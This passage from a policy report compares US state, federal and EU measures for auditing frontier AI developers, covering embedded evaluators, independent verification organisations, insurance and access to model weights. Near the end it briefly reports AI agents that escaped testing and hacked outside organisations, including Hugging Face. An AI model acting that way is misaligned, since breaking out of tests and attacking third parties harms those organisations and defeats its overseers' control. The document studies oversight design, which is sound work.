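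Other supporters of regulation think AB 1 does too little. A companion bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors on it, support both bills but prefer SB 27. It would cap the share of computing power that these developers may use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. They would also have to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, and someone independent would have to verify the reports. An evaluator already on site under AB 1 would be well placed to do this.

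### The First Amendment

A developer could challenge AB 1 on the same grounds as it could a federal law, including the Fourth Amendment's limits on inspections, the protection of trade secrets, and the First Amendment. California has a particularly poor recent record in First Amendment cases.

The Constitution restricts the government's power to make companies speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been lenient with laws that make sellers disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. They are much stricter with laws that make companies give their opinion on a contested subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against the state twice on this point. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle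 categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

The second ruling also contains the best defence of AB 1. The court explained that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might cause no problem. It objected to the California law before it because the risk in question was children seeing speech the state disliked. The risk that an agent will break into a power company's network has nothing to do with disfavoured speech. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon is a harder case, because the harm comes through the information itself. A developer would focus its challenge on assessments of that kind.

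Requiring developers to admit embedded evaluators is less open to a compelled-speech challenge than requiring them to publish reports. A developer that must publish its own view of catastrophic risk can object that the state is compelling its speech, but it can't make that objection to a report that the evaluator writes and signs. If a court struck down parts of the reporting duties, the evaluators' access could survive, provided the legislature had made the provisions separable.

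A developer might also argue that an order blocking a model's release is a restraint on speech. That argument is much weaker against an order to suspend internal agents, which operate computer systems and do not address an audience.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. AB 1 would have effects outside California. A San Francisco company may train its model in a Texas data centre and serve customers in every state, and an order from OES would stop the model for all of them.

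The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how people do business elsewhere. But most of the justices kept an older test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

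AB 1 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and preventing a catastrophe is a substantial local benefit. Assigning evaluators is also easier to defend than the pork ban, at least for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because the evaluators would work at companies headquartered in California. Sending an evaluator to Microsoft's offices in Washington state would be harder because California's officials have no authority to enter them. The state could make access a condition of offering the model to Californians, but it would have little power over a company that used its most dangerous model only internally, in another state.

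### Federal preemption

The most serious threat to AB 1 is that Congress could override it. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which has its own scheme of audits by private firms, would suspend for three years after enactment any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek warned that the draft could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling development. The suspension would almost certainly cover AB 1's evaluators. Nobody has formally introduced the draft. President Trump's 2025 spending package contained a broader moratorium on state AI regulation, as Government Technology reported at the time, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

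The administration has less power without Congress. The Justice Department has a task force for suing over state AI laws, and Moses lists California's among its targets. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to show that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and no federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models. The task force would have a better argument if OES suspended a model that the armed forces were using, because a state may not regulate the federal government's own operations. An exception for federal use would avoid that dispute but leave some sensitive systems running.

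Timing may hurt the bill as much as any lawsuit. California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, and an earlier start requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote. Without an urgency clause, a bill that Becerra signs in 2027 would not apply until January 2028. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors the bill, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If Congress passed the federal draft as written in 2027, California might not be able to send in its evaluators until 2030.

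## Audits by private firms under US law

California would choose the evaluators under AB 1, but most other American proposals let the developer choose. Under these proposals, a company must commission an audit from a private firm, and officials mainly supervise the firm. Accounting firms already audit listed companies on roughly these terms. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement for large frontier developers, and a more ambitious bill is before Congress, but no developer has yet had to undergo an audit under either.

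### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Under this model, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has argued for a version he calls "private governance". According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a non-profit named Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Fathom now promotes it to lawmakers across the country. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which takes no donations from companies.

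In most of these bills the licensed body is an independent verification organisation (IVO). Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't usually choose its examiner. Countrywide's change of agency was an exception, whereas switching verifiers would be normal in a market of IVOs.

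### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside firm every year to audit whether it followed that framework. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed IVO.

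The annual auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, while the IVO judges whether those promises were good enough, a check that SB 53 lacks. Under the IVO's standard, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of thousands of deaths, and a useful enough model could pass and still be quite dangerous. This judgement is more political than technical, and the bill leaves it to the IVO and the official who approves the IVO's methods.

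**IVO access.** The bill requires the developer to give the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needs. This access explicitly covers internal AI use. The developer may impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any significant limit on its access in its report. A developer that refuses access can be penalized up to $1 million a day. The bill comes much closer than any current law to the access Charnock and colleagues recommend, although it does not require anyone to be on site permanently.

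At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven more days to give its opinion of the developer's plan. The developer must then publish a redacted version of the report. If officials think the developer has redacted too much, the Under Secretary can read the full text and decide whether the redactions meet the bill's test.

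The IVO can't order the developer to do anything. Ignoring a recommendation would not in itself break the bill's rules on verification, though the Under Secretary could write regulations that make some fixes compulsory. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can restrict or suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, and disobeying either can cost $10 million a day.

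The Under Secretary grants licences and must revoke one if the IVO loses its independence from the AI industry, seriously departs from its approved plan or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This rule gives IVOs a reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to find.

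The licence matters because the bill removes most other penalties. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO that had assessed the model only over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. But the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed, since their clients would have nobody else to hire.

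The bill also sets no deadline for licensing IVOs. Very large developers get at least a year to hire one, counted from the day the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. The licensing rules are due within 180 days of enactment, but a reluctant administration could postpone the duty to hire an IVO indefinitely by licensing none. The Under Secretary may also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which companies the bill covers.

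### From the Great American AI Act

The same six members had released a discussion draft in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft, described at the time by CQ-Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp, covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act keeps the part on frontier developers but changes it considerably.

Under the draft, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed an IVO to audit its compliance and assess whether its precautions were adequate. The later bill requires IVOs only for the largest companies, which is realistic given how few qualified evaluators exist. It also moves licensing from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the new Under Secretary, adds the emergency orders and cuts the deadline for reporting most serious incidents from 15 days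 to 72 hours. Rep. Trahan's office lists protection for whistleblowers, which would also have helped auditors, in its summary of the draft but not in its summary of the bill.

The bill would override less state law than the draft would, but it would still bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers. Its summary includes no expiry date.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that the company had never before backed a federal audit mandate. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no action on the bill after the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

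### Illinois

Illinois is the only state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after it passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the law firm Akerman estimates is perhaps a dozen companies. Starting in January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

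The auditor's access is narrower than an IVO's would be under the federal bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but does not mention staff or systems. A cooperative developer would presumably arrange interviews anyway, but a reluctant one could supply only documents and argue that the Act requires nothing more. A developer may also restrict note-taking and copying.

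Illinois officials see even less. The developer receives the report, redacts it and sends that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no provision gives any state body an explicit right to the full version. The developer only has to keep a full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Officials could therefore learn that the auditor found a significant deviation without learning what it was. They might obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but they would first need enough evidence to bring one.

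OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, and several trade associations opposed it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that the state had not established the standards or qualified evaluators that the audits would need. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for expertise. The Center is right that few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. But the statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and none exist for frontier AI. Without them, two competent firms could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

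A developer might also challenge the law as too vague. Akerman notes that the statute does not define phrases such as "single incident" and "expert-level assistance", but expects this argument to be hard to win because courts tolerate more vagueness in civil regulation than in criminal law. The legislature also reduced the risk of conflicting duties by allowing Illinois to accept compliance with a federal law instead, provided that law requires audits at least roughly as strict.

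### Massachusetts, California and Connecticut

Illinois auditors check whether a company meets its obligations, while the Massachusetts Senate wants evaluators to test the models themselves. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risk every four months. In August, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the proposal would cause confusion. A company that supports audits in Illinois and Washington may still object to a state-specific testing schedule, particularly if frequent tests could produce embarrassing results.

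The provision may soon fail. The Senate put it into an economic development bill on 24 July, but the House version contains nothing on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. They had still not reached one in early December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), and the bill lapses unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January.

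California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, a bill on IVOs, on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). It is Chapter 179 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). LawAI reported that the bill had failed, an understandable mistake given how much it changed. The version LawAI describes would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an IVO's standards, and the version the California Assembly analysed in July would have created a state commission to write standards, but the signed law does neither.

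The final text of California's bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although Fox-Sowell's article refers to the state's "new audit requirements". The text gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how firms can qualify as IVOs, but Newsom's executive order calls for criteria eight months sooner. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

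According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a public registry of auditors is due by January 2029, after which anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register. Auditors must avoid financial and other ties that would impair their independence, and may not seek a job with a client during its audit. They may apply once the audit is finished, whereas senior bank examiners must wait a year.

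Connecticut encourages audits but does not require them. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a multiyear pilot, and LawAI reports that certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. Virginia legislators have asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system. A bill could follow in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

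| Measure | Latest status | Must a developer hire someone? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | In House committees since July 2026 | Yes: an annual auditor if large, also a licensed IVO if very large |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes: an annual auditor |
| Massachusetts Senate provision | In negotiation; lapses after 5 January 2027 | Yes: an evaluator every four months |
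| Connecticut pilot | Enacted spring 2026 | No, but certification helps in court |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; IVO criteria due by 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registry due by 2029 | No, but auditors must register |

### Who chooses and pays

Developers choose and pay their own auditors under the FRONTIER Act (a federal bill), in Illinois, and apparently in Massachusetts. LawAI calls this a key design flaw, because an auditor that wants to keep its clients has a reason to go easy on them. Facebook's first privacy assessor worked under similar conditions. The federal bill and the Illinois law both ban payments that depend on an audit's result, but neither stops a developer from replacing its auditor the following year.

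The problem may be worse in AI than in accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have a handful of possible customers for that work, so losing one could put it out of business. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, collapsed after the fraud came out. The Transparency Coalition finds this reassuring because it shows that a bad audit can ruin the auditor, but that risk didn't make Andersen careful enough. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

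Congress responded to the Enron scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, required the lead audit partner to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act leaves conflicts of interest largely to regulation, so the Under Secretary could copy some of these rules. They would rule out an IVO that also earns money helping the developer sell its products, but they would not change who pays the IVO.

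Having the state assign auditors, as in AB 1, more directly prevents developers from choosing their own. With pooled fees, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, instead of paying their auditors themselves. The best evidence for combining the two comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment by Esther Duflo and three other economists, the regulator assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

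Pollution is easier to check than AI risk, though. A second inspector can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but two honest evaluators may disagree about whether an AI agent would misbehave outside a test. Assigning auditors at random also requires a pool of qualified firms, which doesn't yet exist. A regulator with only three qualified firms could still rotate them and set their fees.

### Compulsory insurance

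LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, whereas an IVO with legal immunity might lose only its licence. The insurer therefore has a reason to look closely before setting a price. If developers could not operate without cover, the insurer could also demand access as a condition of the policy. American boiler insurers, which sell inspection as much as insurance, have employed their own inspectors since the 1860s.

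Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes, so their prices would be guesses. The damage from a very bad event could also exceed what any insurer would agree to cover, and an insurer has nothing more to lose once damage passes the policy's limit. American nuclear operators face the same difficulty. They must buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves, but federal law caps the total they owe.

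Insurance also depends on liability, because an insurer covers only what a court would make the developer pay. Victims may struggle to prove that a particular model caused their loss. If inspectors find something alarming, the insurer can raise the premium and say nothing to the government. So insurance seems better as an addition to audits than as a replacement, perhaps with a duty to report serious findings to a regulator. Insurance might be most useful for ordinary, frequent harms from AI, where insurers could build a claims history.

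### What an auditor needs

An independent auditor can still reach a worthless conclusion if it sees only what the developer selects. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. A yearly document review under the Illinois law would fall near the bottom of that scale. The access rights in the FRONTIER Act could support more ambitious audits. But Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels unfeasible as of January 2026, so a clean IVO report would not prove that a company is hiding nothing.

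A simple improvement would be to make auditors state, on a standard scale, the level of assurance their work supports. The FRONTIER Act already requires the IVO to describe its methods and any limits on its assessment. A scale would let a regulator compare reports without reconstructing what each auditor was able to do.

Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internals was decisive for catching false answers from a developer, which suggests that legislators should match access to the task. Much of a compliance audit consists of checking whether a company has told the truth about itself, yet the Illinois law does not clearly give auditors access to systems of any kind. Although the finding comes from toy models, it is a reason not to assume that documents are enough for compliance audits, even if these sound simpler than other audits.

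Goyal and colleagues also say auditors need data and computing power, among other things, but neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act mentions computing. The Hugging Face investigators used computing credits that OpenAI donated. An IVO on a fixed fee would save money by running fewer tests, and one that relied on donated credits would have to ask the developer for more whenever it wanted to investigate further. A law could instead require developers to supply a set amount of computing power and let the auditor decide how to use it.

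### An industry-funded regulator

Congress could create a single private regulator that every frontier developer has to join, instead of letting several IVOs compete. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by compulsory fees they pay. FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines their records, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a similar industry-funded body.

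Such a body could pay market salaries, and a developer could not switch to a more lenient one or cut off its income. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so few of them have much individual influence over it. An AI version might depend on five or six companies for its budget, its technical knowledge and most of its recruits. Its board would need a majority of outsiders, and a government agency would have to approve its budget so that members could not underfund it.

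Under the Constitution, a private organisation may help to enforce federal law only if a government agency makes the final decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could halt a model on its own authority would invite the same challenge. IVOs mostly avoid this problem because, under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO gives an opinion and the Secretary of Commerce issues the order.

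### Government access before release

Under the Trump administration, federal agencies have meanwhile started examining models directly. Days before the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June 2026, the president signed an executive order to establish what Mollenkamp described as voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Officials can get access up to 30 days before a release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

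Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the reviews are voluntary only in name. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks is unlikely to feel free to refuse a review, even though no law requires companies to submit models and the export controls rest on separate legal powers. In early November The Information reported that the administration would not disclose how the testing works, so outsiders can't tell what officials ask for or what happens when a company refuses.

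Unlike this informal route, even a weak audit statute lets a company read its obligations and challenge them in court. The FRONTIER Act would also restrict the informal route. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the Act's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the developer requested one. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a model away from foreign buyers.

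## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which lets officials demand access to AI, is the closest thing yet to a universal mandate. It became law in August 2024 and has applied in stages since. It has no minimum company size, so it can cover a bank with a credit-scoring model, a college that uses software to select students, or a city that uses an algorithm to assess benefit claims. It also covers foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU. But it only gives officials a right to ask for access, and it leaves most everyday uses of AI alone, such as a two-person firm's use of a chatbot to draft invoices.

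National authorities check the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an AI Office that checks general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

### High-risk systems

A system is high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes or is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the purposes, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Under the Act, the company that develops such a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer.

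Each country appoints market surveillance authorities, the kind of bodies that already check that toys and machines are safe. According to *Article 74*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, these authorities get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, remotely if appropriate. To get the source code, an authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents were not enough.

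EU product law also gives the authorities general powers to demand information, inspect without notice, enter business premises, and buy a product under a false name to take it apart. These powers also cover deployers, which matters because only providers have to hand over data sets. For AI in banking, the authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor. For AI used by police, border guards and courts, it is usually the data protection authority.

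Article 77 gives access to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce discrimination law. Until this year's amendments, the Act let these bodies request documentation directly. Now they ask the market surveillance authority, which must get any documents it does not have from the company without undue delay. Companies deal with one office, but the rights bodies depend on another agency's speed and its view of what is necessary. They keep any powers they have under other laws. If the documents don't settle the matter, they can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

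Under Article 78, officials may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete data they no longer need. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the main duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving false information to an authority. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones.

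### What the digital omnibus postponed

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and delayed them. Systems with a sensitive purpose now have until 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

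White & Case point out that the delay affects only Chapter III of the Act, which contains the requirements. The access powers are in a different chapter, so they formally apply already. An authority could use them today to ask for a technical file, but no provider has to write one yet. It effectively cannot obtain source code either, because that power depends on checking compliance with requirements that do not apply yet.

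A system already on the market when the requirements begin may stay exempt permanently, because the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling new copies of the same model. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid major redesigns afterwards. But many AI products change every few months, and vendors and regulators are likely to argue over which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the Act is stricter with government than with business in this respect.

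### Training data and code for a hiring system

Suppose a logistics company with 600 employees and an annual turnover of €80 million buys software that ranks job applicants. The national equality body receives complaints that the software marks down women who have taken parental leave. In early 2028, the body asks for the training data and the code.

As the deployer, the employer has only the system's logs, which it must keep for at least six months, and its own records of whom it interviewed. The vendor has the technical file and the data sets. The equality body therefore goes to the market surveillance authority, which requests the file and data sets from the vendor and the logs from the employer. The data sets contain thousands of old job applications, so data protection law limits what the officials may do with them.

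The authority can now check how many people with career gaps were in the training data and how the system learned to score them. It can also submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a year's leave. If the application with the leave always ranks lower, the authority has the evidence it needs without the code. The vendor will argue this if the authority asks for the code too early. The authority would have a stronger case for requesting the code if the tests gave inconsistent results that the documentation could not explain.

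An authority might also learn little from the source code, because a machine-learning system's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. Article 74 mentions only source code, and the Commission's rules for general-purpose models list code and weights separately, so the vendor could argue that Article 74 doesn't include weights. An authority that can run the system as often as it likes may not need the weights, but the Act would be clearer if it specified whether Article 74 covers them.

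Many vendors build such products on another company's general-purpose model. If this vendor did so, it would have no access to the model's training data, and the authority would have to ask the AI Office to get the missing information from the model's developer. If the developer sold the hiring product itself, the AI Office would handle the whole case.

If the employer withheld its logs, it could be fined at most €2.4 million, or 3% of its turnover. The omnibus extended the lower cap on fines to companies of this size.

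This assumes that the system came onto the market after 2 December 2027 or has changed significantly since. If the vendor launched it in 2026 and did not change the design, the equality body would have to rely on national discrimination law. An employer that built its own system would be both provider and deployer, and would have to give access to its own data and possibly its code.

### General-purpose models

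Under Article 91, the AI Office can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system and notes that a developer can be fined for giving no answer or an incomplete or misleading one.

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to examine a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

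The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, the same threshold as in California's AB 1. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI figures that put about 18 models above that threshold in May 2026. The AI Office can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows much deeper access than an interface. Officials can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to change the model's state during a test. The access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of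 the provider". Charnock and colleagues recommended similar access for embedded evaluators, but their proposal relied on developers agreeing to it. The Commission must specify the access it wants in each case, and that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, but only where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Such logs help the developer protect its secrets, but they also show it which weaknesses the evaluators are looking for. Switching them off protects the evaluation but sacrifices some security, since the developer would find it harder to trace a leak.

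The Commission chooses the experts. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months, but these ties do not automatically exclude an expert. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. METR and most other experienced evaluators have recently worked with developers, so the Commission may often have to choose between independence and experience.

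Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, warns developers that failing to provide access may by itself trigger enforcement. Fines are again capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. Otherwise, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine.

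### Inspecting the company

Article 92 gives access to a model, but not to engineers' messages or to the people who respond to alarms.

The omnibus partly filled this gap for AI systems, but not for the models beneath them. The AI Office now supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT, and AI that is part of a very large online platform. It can inspect these companies remotely or on site. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists and a court's permission where national law requires it. They can also order a company to preserve data and explain how a system works, and can bring in outside auditors. A company that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

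These are real inspection powers, but they may be least useful where the risk from internal AI use is greatest. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in San Francisco, where an EU official can't call on the police to enforce an inspection. If a company refused a remote inspection of its American systems, the Commission would have to rely on fines and the threat of losing European customers. The inspectors also need a link to a product, which an unreleased model used only by the developer's own staff may not have.

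### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not provide for monitors stationed permanently inside companies. The closest thing to a continuous presence is a provision in the July rules that covers information developers share in real time through an interface, for as long as the Commission decides. This provision could become the basis for remote monitoring, which bank supervisors have come to prefer, but the rules don't require any developer to set up a real-time feed.

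Most systems that the Act classes as "high-risk" because of their sensitive purpose, including hiring software, do not need an outside check before sale. Their providers assess their own compliance.

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or operates them. The exemption therefore includes a contractor's targeting software but not systems used for ordinary police work. If an agency uses a system for both civilian and military purposes, the Act covers the civilian use.

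Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Whether it applies has already become the main legal question about the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers argue the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's reach.

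The Commission has some reasonable replies. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents were in the real world once they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that it never planned such a test. The Commission may have a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the break-in. OpenAI released that model that summer, and the developer of a model on the market has to manage its risks. The unreleased research prototype is a harder case because, if the lawyers are right, the EU's access powers do not cover it.

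### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, goes further. According to CSIS, developers who sign it commit to using independent evaluators unless the model is similar to another that they already consider safe enough, or they can't find suitable experts. Companies complained that even this commitment went beyond the Act. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

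The second exception could often excuse a developer, because so few people can do this work. The first relies on the developer's own view that a new model resembles an old one. The Code also has limited legal force. Developers that do not sign it, such as Meta in 2025, can use other means to show that they comply with the Act. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve the Code and give it general validity across the EU.

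The Code also asks for a kind of internal audit. A signatory must make someone responsible for checking whether its management of systemic risk is adequate, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). The results go to the board. The company decides whether employees, an outside firm or both do the checking.

An internal auditor may see things that outside monitors miss, though a company can replace an auditor who causes trouble. Gomez and colleagues found that the outside checks developers commissioned up to late 2025 mostly tested particular models or security measures, and rarely covered how the company was run or how it used models before release. They suggest that internal auditors look at access controls, logs, incident response, and who can override a decision to delay a release. An auditor reviewing incident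 response at OpenAI before June 2026 could have asked what the staff on call should do when a test sets off a security alert. The AI Office can also demand the auditor's report and use it to decide where to look.

### The first requests

Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission could not compel either company to answer until its enforcement powers began two days later. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

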